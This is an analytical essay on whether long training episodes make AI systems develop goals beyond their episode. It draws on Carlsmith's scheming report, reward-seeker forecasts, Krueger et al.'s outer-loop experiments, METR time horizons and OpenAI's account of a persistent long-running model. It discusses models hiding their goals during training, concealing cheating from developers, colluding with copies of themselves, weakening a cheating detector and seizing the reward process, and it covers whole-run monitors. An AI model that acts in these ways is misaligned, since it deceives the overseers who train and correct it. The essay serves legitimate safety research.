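The Open Philanthropy report *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers call one, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training update for that action. Training can directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences within that period, but not later ones, because no update depends on them. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, and it may last only minutes. The idea is close to the optimization horizon, but Carlsmith measures it in calendar time instead of steps. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode ends.

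Either kind of episode can be longer than the other. Under MONA the incentivized episode is a single step, however long the task. But if a trainer rewards a chatbot when the user comes back the next week, the incentivized episode lasts a week, even if the conversation took two minutes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a less obvious case. A language model attempts the same task several times with the record of earlier attempts still in view. The designers call each attempt an episode, and the environment resets between attempts. But the model can use what it learned in the first attempt during the third, and if the trainer credits the early exploration with the later reward, the incentivized episode covers all the attempts.

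Carlsmith also warns against treating the prediction of one token as an episode, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why. When a language model predicts a token, it can use internal results from earlier in the text, and the training signal flows back through that connection. Training therefore tunes the computation at each token to help predict later tokens too. This is compatible with Harris's point that pretraining is blind to consequences, because the model can prepare for later text but can't change it.

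*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model's own policy sets the length of its training episodes, because the model determines when to stop. Trainers often impose length limits. ThinkPrune, for example, gives no reward to responses over a token limit and lowers that limit each round.

A token limit says nothing about dates, and Carlsmith thinks this matters. During training a model might learn that it has 100 clicks or 500 simulated steps to get something done. It is unclear what that budget becomes when a user takes three days to reply. He thinks the mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays inside the episode only if something confines it to a stretch of calendar time, or if it doesn't concern later consequences at all. (Wanting each answer to be honest is a goal of the latter sort.)

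### Why length adds no direct pressure

Carlsmith's main argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training never directly rewards them, and penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem but spends them writing an impassioned letter to the world, aiming to make an eventual solution more likely. The model earns no reward, and training weakens whatever led it to write the letter.

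The argument applies equally to long episodes. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes, with updates that depend on what its actions led to a month later. This training pressures the model to care about what happens within the month, but not about distant galaxies in five trillion years, and it selects against a model that gives up reward this month for the sake of those galaxies. Lengthening the episode extends the period whose outcomes affect training, but outcomes after the episode still go unrewarded.

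How strongly training works against a beyond-episode goal depends on how often pursuing that goal lowers the reward. Suppose a model sometimes acts on the goal "get gold coins by the end of the episode" and sometimes on "get gold coins for ever". The two goals earn the same reward except in episodes where the model can give up coins now for more after the episode ends. If such chances are so rare that taking them lowers the success rate from 50% to 49%, training pushes only weakly against this one habit. Even if the model acts on each goal half the time, it takes about 40,000 attempts for the accumulated push to reach twice the accumulated noise. If the software resets everything between episodes and the model can't affect anything outside, the reward favours neither goal.

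Other factors then determine which goal the model has. Carlsmith's basic reason to expect the longer one is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learned "solve the problem I've been given" might still care about the problem when the five minutes are up. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments for why an AI might look past its episode, makes the same point with an AI that collects stamps and gets its reward each evening. "Maximize stamps" is a simpler goal than "maximize stamps until 11:59 pm today". This is a reason to expect beyond-episode goals, but not to expect more of them from longer episodes, because, as Carlsmith notes, "five minutes" isn't clearly a simpler limit than "a month".

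He still thinks that long episodes raise the probability at least somewhat. His most concrete reason is that a model's motives might be a tangle of heuristics, habits of attention and beliefs, with no separable goal that training can swap for another. A schemer would then need many future-oriented parts, not just a new goal. Models trained on month-long episodes would already have more of those parts, since they are used to reasoning about distant consequences and are better at predicting them. More speculatively, they might also think more about what happens after the episode, which would give their goals something to focus on. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model that already cares about a year is more likely than one that cares about five minutes to come to care about the indefinite future, but he says he doesn't know how to justify it.

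The first of these reasons is the strongest, but it depends on a model's planning ability and goals being entangled. If they were separate, like a satnav's route-finder and destination, short episodes could train the general planning ability, and long ones would add little that bears on scheming. Nobody has shown which description fits large language models better.

Trainers can make the penalty on beyond-episode goals much larger by offering the model trades between coins now and coins later, and training against the choice to wait, as Carlsmith suggests. If the trades widen the gap from one percentage point to ten, about 400 attempts have the same effect as 40,000. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins forever might see the offer as a test and take the coins now so that training doesn't change its goal.

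### Short episodes that train for distant results

Carlsmith separately considers the case where developers want an AI to pursue a long-term goal. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over a year can't run many year-long episodes, but it can have people judge, after an hour or a day, whether the AI's work looks likely to raise profit over the year. Greenblatt's hourly reviews of a six-month project are a version of this.

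The updates then depend on a forecast of the consequences rather than the consequences themselves. With perfect forecasts, they would be the same as the updates from waiting a year. Carlsmith still counts only actual consequences toward the incentivized episode, so on his definition the profit lies beyond it. But if the judges are good enough, and hard enough to fool, a model can earn the most reward by really working for long-term profit, since it wastes no effort on thinking about the judges. He compares this to an employee whose supervisor can always tell whether this quarter's work will pay off.

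*Non-myopia stories* gives an example close to ordinary practice and credits the argument to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An AI adds one feature to a program per episode, and a programmer scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. To find features that score well, the AI might learn to simulate releasing a feature and count the users. It would then choose actions for their effects long after its short episode ends.

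A model rewarded on judges' forecasts of long-term results may learn to please the judges rather than pursue those results. If it does take on the long-term goal, how far ahead it looks depends on the horizon the judges had in mind, not on the length of the episode. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are noisier than results. A judge may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss that it will also harm other people, whereas a reward given after three years could reflect the harm. Short episodes with forward-looking judges could therefore teach the wrong long-term goal more easily than long episodes would, so episode length is a poor measure of this risk.

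### Shah's reply to the risk argument

Rohin Shah, who leads work on alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for the company, he accepted that it would be quite easy for developers to accidentally train an AI to deceive people. But he doesn't expect them to run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, and guesses the attempts will last "a week or a month at most". The natural prediction is then an AI that takes every opportunity to cheat for a high score by the end of the week. He thinks an AI would have reason to take over the world only if its goals reached much further ahead than that.

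He also concedes that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, so he calls the danger plausible and works on it. His prediction is therefore the no-direct-pressure argument with a numerical estimate added. It has the same gap, because it covers only what the reward favours and not whatever else shapes the model.

An agent that takes a turn every ten seconds gets through about 60,000 turns in a week, more than 900 times as many as in the 64-turn software repair. If the agent can still complete its tasks, training on such long episodes could select strongly for recovery. Carlsmith notes that a model that wants only reward on its current episode has an incentive to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process, if the attempt would bring it reward before the episode ends. Very few such attempts could do so within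 five minutes, but more could within a month. Shah's argument gives good reason to expect less ambitious goals, but weaker reason to expect that pursuing them would be harmless.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a coherently goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, is aware of how its training works, and has trained on varied, long, real-world tasks. So he doesn't consider scheming the most likely outcome either, and he suggests shorter tasks as one remedy.

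### Which reward a reward-seeker wants

If Shah is right and training produces systems that chase reward, the episode boundary matters again, because these systems can differ in which reward they seek. An on-episode reward-seeker wants the reward that will reinforce its current actions, so it has no stake in what happens to other copies of the model. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger self, such as every copy that runs on the same weights. It might cooperate with those copies, hide its cheating so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploits, and behave much like a schemer.

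Early in reinforcement learning, a model may more naturally see itself as one AI across episodes than as the AI in a single episode. Pretraining text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as a single thing. Developers also train a consistent character into their models, and Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models aims at a stable identity. Weak evidence suggests that models think this way. In one transcript, a model that researchers had built to cheat was asked to write instructions for a cheating detector. It reasoned about how to weaken the detector, although nobody would use it in that episode. However, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

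Whether training corrects a model that seeks reward beyond its own episode depends on whether episodes affect one another. Suppose a developer follows each task with a second episode that rewards the model for honestly reporting any cheating in the first. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might keep quiet to protect the loophole for later copies, and would then score lower on the report. A similar conflict arises when several copies of a model work on one codebase and each earns reward for its own part, since helping another copy takes time from its own work. Leaving hints for future episodes also uses up steps, and a monitor may penalise it.

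Most current training seems to keep episodes separate, so a model has no opportunity to help copies of itself in other episodes, and training has no chance to penalise the wish to do so. This separation protects any goal extending beyond the episode that the model acquired elsewhere, such as in pretraining. Training that let episodes interact and scored each one only on its own result would select against such a goal, unless the model learned to hide it.

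A model guards its wider goal when it hides that goal during training to keep it from changing. This is hard for a beyond-episode reward-seeker for three reasons. Like any schemer, it needs extra reasoning. It also has constant opportunities in training to gain reward for other copies, so it is more tempted to reveal itself than an AI that wants, say, paperclips and knows it can't get any yet. And it is so similar to a reward-seeker that cares only about the current episode that a small change to the weights might convert it into one before it had learned to guard its goal.

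The similarity might also let an on-episode reward-seeker drift toward the wider goal after release, for instance through notes that copies leave for one another. Most tests would already be over by then. A reward-seeker already has much of the knowledge that goal-guarding requires, because it has to understand the people and programs that judge it. Tests before release could also favour goal-guarding models, as they could other schemers.

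One tentative forecast from 2026 divides near-future reward-seekers as follows:

| Kind of reward-seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, guards its goal | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, doesn't guard its goal | 20% |

The estimate assumes that near-future models probably won't be good at guarding their goals, that their sense of self is malleable, and that some interaction between training episodes is likely. These are judgements, not measurements. The figures are shares among reward-seekers, so they don't show how likely a model is to be a reward-seeker. Still, 45% is a lot for the two kinds whose goals extend beyond the episode, given that no reward directly favours such goals.

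The line between the kinds can move if someone changes the rewards later. A 2026 post from Redwood Research discusses people or AIs who might reinforce a model's past actions long after it took them. Developers control the reward fairly tightly during training, but they can't stop distant parties from offering competing rewards. A model that took such an offer seriously would have an incentive that extended years ahead, even if it wanted only the reward for its current actions.

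### How incentives cross the boundary

Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, with a day as the intuitive episode. Always giving earns 10 points a day and always taking earns 1, but the basic policy gradient doesn't discover giving. Today's agent can't change what yesterday's agent gave it, so giving scores 1 point less than taking that day, whether or not yesterday's agent gave. If the agent gives with probability $p$, the average push on giving is $-p(1-p)$.

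Carlsmith was unsure about this when he wrote, because an agent without information about yesterday's choice would get more reward than it expected on a good day, and that might reinforce whatever led to it. Suppose good and bad days are equally likely and the agent gives half the time, so that it expects 5.5 points. On a good day, giving gets a credit of +4.5 and taking gets +5.5. On a bad day, they get −5.5 and −4.5. Taking gets 1 more point of credit on both kinds of day, so the unexpected rewards add noise to the updates without changing their average direction. This holds as long as today's choice is independent of yesterday's.

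GRPO itself adds a small penalty for helping another attempt. If one attempt in a group of eight helps another succeed, the group's average reward rises by an eighth of the reward for success, so the helper's credit falls by the same amount before division by the standard deviation.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on a game of this kind. A learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and earns these rewards:

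| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1, so constant cooperation averages 0 per step and constant defection averages −1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, which should make the learner defect because only immediate reward counts. They treated cooperation as a failure, since it meant the learner was acting for later reward. Plain policy-gradient learners almost always defected.

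They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs 10, 100 or 1,000 learners side by side. After every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes the copies' learning rates. The learners now often cooperated, although the rewards and the inner algorithm were the same. Cooperation was most common with large populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with small $T$, which gives the outer loop more chances to select one.

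The second test was a prediction task. A learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best immediate guess for both was 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other on the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error on the current step, but reduces the error on the next step by the other number's whole variance. The learner guessed near 0 under plain training, while population-based training often pushed its guess above 0.5.

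The learners cooperated even at $T=1$, when the outer loop evaluates a single step and seems unable to detect a delayed payoff. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picks up a correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago and is receiving the reward for that earlier move. To separate the effect of this correlation from that of the delayed payoff, they replaced the outer loop with one that adjusts the learners to maximise total reward over $T$ steps, and it produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each move, with no outer loop. An agent that has cooperated for a while keeps earning 0 for cooperating, and one that has defected for a while keeps earning −1/2 for defecting, so the two moves can have equal average rewards. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled on cooperating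 most of the time. But the researchers had to start it in the cooperative state with one bad experience of defecting, and without such a start it always learned to defect.

They also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next learner there. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, though cooperation still reached up to 20% with ten learners and $T=1$. Starting every episode on a fresh copy of a computer, as coding-agent training does, similarly keeps an agent from benefiting from what it did in earlier episodes.

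The remedy failed in the third experiment, which imitates online training, where a system keeps learning from the people it serves. A news recommender predicted which of ten kinds of article each of ten kinds of user would click. Showing a user an article made that kind of user more interested in its topic, and users drifted away if they disliked what they saw. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable users. With an outer loop over 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change above about 60% accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did little, probably because each recommender's users had become so different that the best recommendations differed too.

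All these learners were tiny. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number, and an outer loop can easily find a cooperative value for it by copying. Finding a long-term goal in a network with billions of weights is a much larger search. Carlsmith considers a loop that trains 1,000 game-playing agents for 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This loop favours sacrificing early games for the final one, but choosing one agent of 1,000 gives at most 10 bits of selection, while the gradient adjusts every weight after every game. He thinks outer loops generally select much more weakly than gradient descent. The same reasoning applies to engineers who try several training setups and keep the best, which *Non-myopia stories* treats as an informal outer loop. Picking one of 16 candidate models gives at most 4 bits, and it is unclear whether that is enough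 to matter.

A commenter under *Non-myopia stories* ranked the possible routes to non-myopia, with the simplicity of long-term goals first, outer loops second and rewards that estimate future consequences third. Another objected that the training the post describes wouldn't produce a stamp maximiser, only a system that repeats whatever behaviour brought stamps before. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving language models the prisoner's dilemma, which would at least show whether a large model gives up reward to benefit its later self.

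### Training on near goals and testing on distant ones

Shah's concession concerns whether learning on short tasks carries over to long ones. The most direct evidence on steering ability comes from *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025), which studies agents that must reach a given target situation, such as a position in a maze. An agent has horizon generalization if training on nearby targets also makes it succeed at distant ones.

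Their theory relies on a property they call planning invariance, which means that an agent takes the same action toward a distant target as it would toward a waypoint on the best route there. Suppose such an agent can reach every target up to 10 steps away by the best route. A target 20 steps away has a waypoint 10 steps along. The agent already heads for that waypoint correctly, and it acts the same way when it aims at the final target, so it gets that right too. Repeating the argument covers 40 steps, then 80, and so on without limit. One way to build in the property is to choose actions using an estimated distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so that going straight to a target is never longer than going by way of somewhere else. The distance can differ by direction, since climbing a hill can take longer than coming down.

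Real agents lose some success each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues call the fraction that survives a doubling $\eta$. If success is perfect up to some distance, which we can count as 1, the total of the agent's success over all distances is at worst

$$1 + \eta + 2\eta^2 + 4\eta^3 + \cdots = 1 + \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

for $\eta$ below 1/2, and infinite from 1/2 upward. At $\eta = 0.1$ it is 1.125, hardly better than no generalization.

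In a simple navigation task, agents trained only on short trips. A policy that used measured travel times, corrected to obey the triangle inequality, generalised almost perfectly to longer ones. Among the neural-network agents, the one with the inequality built into its design kept about 80% of its success each time the trip length doubled, while agents with a simpler distance measure kept about 50%. Across the methods, agents with more planning invariance also generalised better. The exception was a random agent, which is perfectly invariant because it ignores its target, but can't reliably reach nearby targets and so has no success to extend to longer trips.

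The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on targets at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalised partly, but none perfectly. The method with the built-in inequality again kept more of its success than a standard method in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, at distances up to 50 metres.

If a coding agent succeeded at every one-hour task and kept 80% of its success rate each time task length doubled, it would succeed at about 21% of 128-hour tasks without having trained on any. If it kept 50%, it would succeed at under 1%. Myers and colleagues leave language agents to future work, so these figures only illustrate how much success on long tasks depends on $\eta$, the fraction kept at each doubling.

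The result makes the length of training episodes a weaker guide to how long a task an agent can keep steering through. We can learn much less from it about beyond-episode goals, because the researchers gave the agent each distant target. An agent could have excellent horizon generalization and still stop pursuing a target as soon as it arrived or someone set a new one.

The proof also assumes that the agent has learned to reach nearby goals from every possible starting point, and that pursuing distant goals doesn't take it into unfamiliar situations. A maze can meet both assumptions. A year-long engineering project, however, includes situations in which an agent trained on hour-long tasks has probably never started, such as a half-finished migration after two colleagues have left and a customer is angry. A trainer could cover these situations by starting short episodes in the middle of long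 projects, and the agent might then learn to steer through a whole project without a single long episode.

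## Longer agent tasks and the persistence observed so far

The length of the tasks an agent completes doesn't show how long its training episodes were if agents can learn to complete long projects by training on short episodes. How long people leave agents running in ordinary use is also a separate measure, because a run can last for days without containing a long task. All three lengths have probably grown since 2023, but only task length has a public record of measurements.

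### METR's time horizon

METR's current test has more than a hundred software tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
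| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 update, which introduced a new version of the test (METR, 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

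On its page of new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. Estimates below that level are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range that equals more than fourteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its collection has few very long tasks and that people have often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. She still took the result seriously. In January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she thought that was much too low.

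METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

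*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether each doubling of a time horizon represents the same improvement. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian relaxed this assumption and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises at a nearly constant rate elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so we should be careful about reading it as a seventeenfold gain in the ability to see a task through.

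METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also includes a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

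Records of ordinary work give lower figures than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's research tasks without help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

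Some of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the relevant field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam also compares company data with extrapolated time horizons, not measured ones. Researchers also tend to delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam seems right on his main point, that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear pass or fail, while plenty of real work lacks one.

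Reinforcement learning on outcomes also needs tasks that a program can check, so this bias may make METR's tasks resemble what models train on more closely than ordinary office work does. The benchmark horizon could then be a fair guide to how long a task an agent can handle under training-like conditions, and a poor guide to how well that ability carries over to office work.

### How long agents run in use

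An agent's running time depends on its speed, how long it waits, and how many jobs people give it. An agent might finish in an hour a task that takes a person two days. It might also spend days watching a process that needs one decision at the end. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Monitoring can take a long time, but much of it is waiting, so it may be easier than a shorter coding job.

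Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. A session can contain many episodes, and one episode can span several sessions. An agent that spends a night fixing 200 unrelated bugs has a long session made of short episodes, and doesn't need to remember anything for more than a few minutes. An agent that spends the same night moving one database to a new system has to remember at 5 a.m. why it changed a table at midnight.

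At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000, up 105%. This increase could come from longer runs, more agents working in parallel or a more expensive model, so it doesn't show how long agents run. OpenAI describes runs that last hours, days or even weeks, but doesn't say how common they are.

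### What developers disclose about training episodes

Researchers who publish their methods usually report how many turns an attempt takes, from nearly 40 for Yin and colleagues' search agents to as many as 100 for the desktop agents in Zhang's survey. They report elapsed time less often, but we can estimate it. At ten seconds a turn, a 64-turn software repair takes about 11 minutes and a 100-turn attempt about 17. Running a five-minute test suite twelve times would add an hour.

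These attempts are short compared with the tasks at the top of METR's table. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew at least sixteenfold. If training episodes had grown in proportion, a 64-turn repair would have grown to about 1,000 turns. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the figures that would show whether this happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model designed to work for very long periods but doesn't give the number of turns, tokens or hours in a training attempt.

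Outside reviewers can't fill the gap either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment was about the pace of research, but the same commercial reason applies to training methods. Shah's guess of a week or a month at most for future attempts therefore comes from general knowledge of the field, and people without access to a developer's records can't check it.

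Training can also continue after a summary has replaced the agent's record, as in Yin and colleagues' method. After the first summary, the agent's own notes are its only source for its aim and earlier findings, so its persistence depends on what they contain. If notes that omit a key finding lead to failure, training strengthens the agent's tendency to record such findings.

The score gives no such protection to instructions that don't affect it. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program without touching a certain folder, and the checker only runs the tests. Failing tests remind the agent of the repair each time it runs them, but the rule about the folder is kept only in its notes. If each summary keeps the rule 95% of the time, the chance that it survives is 60% after ten summaries and 36% after twenty. If the rule is lost, the agent would pursue the repair just as persistently, but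 it would no longer know to leave the folder alone.

### OpenAI's account of a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described limited internal use of a general-purpose model on very long tasks. The company said this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, about two months earlier. The model often kept trying at obstacles where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Some of its behavior was unwanted, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed it. The company paused access, made changes, and restored limited access.

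This is the clearest public report so far of the behaviour that the selection argument predicts, and the model was built for the conditions in which that behaviour should appear. But it is a single account from the developer and gives no rates, so a reader can't tell whether the model persisted past an obstacle in half its runs or in one in a thousand.

Longer runs also produce more incidents even if the agent's disposition stays the same. Suppose an agent takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps. A 64-step run contains such an action 0.6% of the time, and a 5,000-step run 39% of the time. OpenAI similarly says that persistence gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. Testing whether the model had become more inclined to persist would require comparing its behavior with an earlier model's at the same obstacle, after runs of the same length.

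Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of longer training episodes. The new model was more capable, and a more capable model has less reason to give up when something blocks it because it has more ways forward. OpenAI had also designed the model for long autonomous work, which probably involved different tasks, instructions and mixtures of rewards as well as longer attempts. Because all of these changed together, the account fits equally well with Christiano's view that competence drives the change and Soares's view that length does.

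OpenAI's most useful finding for the selection argument is that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned through longer runs. Better recall should have made little difference if the whole problem had been a drive to finish regardless of the instructions. At least part of the trouble seems to have come from the agent keeping its aim but losing track of the conditions attached to it. The finding also implies that developers can train agents to keep following instructions, using the same kind of long attempts that strengthen persistence in reaching outcomes. OpenAI doesn't report how much the training helped or how long the runs were.

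OpenAI's other main change was a monitor that reviews a run as a whole instead of one action at a time, since a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. The replayed runs did not always repeat the original behaviour, partly because of randomness, so some of the misbehaviour was a matter of chance even in this notably persistent model.

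### Whether failures on longer tasks are coherent

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail because they consistently pursue something wrong or because they behave erratically and pursue nothing in particular. The title refers to an earlier suggestion by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

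They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so 0 means a model always fails in the same way and 1 means its failures have no pattern.

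On SWE-bench, for instance, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's tests each attempt passed. If a task has four tests, one agent might pass the first three every time and never pass the fourth, while another passes each test in a random 75% of its attempts. Both fail a quarter of the tests on average. The first agent's bias squared is 0.25 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent's bias squared is 0.0625 and its variance is 0.1875, so its error-incoherence is 0.75.

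Besides SWE-bench, they used difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and questions about AI risk. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where they could measure it. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although their average accuracy was about the same.

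Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their failures became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps toward it.

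They conclude that when very capable systems fail on very hard tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents and will less often come from steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If they are right, the risk argument is considerably weaker, because an agent that behaves erratically in long runs is unlikely to work around the people trying to stop it.

Error-incoherence is less direct evidence about persistence than this suggests, because it describes only the failures that remain. If an agent passes a single pass-or-fail test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $p$. In the earlier example of 100 steps with random setbacks, the agent that recovers from 90% of setbacks finishes 82% of its attempts and has an error-incoherence of 0.82, while the agent that never recovers finishes 13% and has an error-incoherence of 0.13.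 Recovering from more random setbacks therefore raises error-incoherence and makes the remaining failures look more like chance.

By the same formula, error-incoherence on SWE-bench would have fallen with length if longer tasks merely lowered every test's pass rate. It rose, so failures in longer attempts must have spread over more tests that the agent sometimes passed. One possible explanation is that agents fail short tasks mostly because they lack some skill, and so fail the same tests each time, while on long tasks they go wrong in different places.

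An attempt may also run long because the agent is already lost and keeps searching. When Hägele and colleagues instructed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is closer to a controlled test of length than the split at the median, and it points weakly in the other direction. They suspect that models backtrack and correct themselves more when given more room to reason.

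Averaging several answers had a stronger effect. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An error that was 60% variance would be about 27% variance after averaging four answers. An agent usually can't average this way, because its first attempt changes files or sends messages. It has to notice and correct its own mistakes during the run, an ability that outcome reward on long tasks should strengthen. The paper can be read as evidence that this ability in 2025 models had not kept up with the length of their attempts.

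The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their tasks probably contained little of the bias that arises when the reward differs from what the trainers wanted. They worry that where the reward is wrong, this bias would come to dominate as models improve, because training reduces all the other errors. In the coding example from Mallen and Shlegeris, in which one test of twenty is wrong, a better-trained agent satisfies the wrong test every time. Tasks with correct answer keys can show that agents are erratic when they fall short of the right goal, but they are much less informative about agents that have learned to score well on a wrong one.

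### Losing the goal during a run

An agent can also begin with the right goal and drift away from it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and list forgetting an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and quietly drifting from the original goal among the typical failures. They define an agent as coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving idea of the goal and the plan. This differs from low error-incoherence as Hägele and colleagues measure it. An agent that always abandons a repair after an hour to tidy the documentation has drifted from its goal, but their measure would count the failure as bias because it happens every time.

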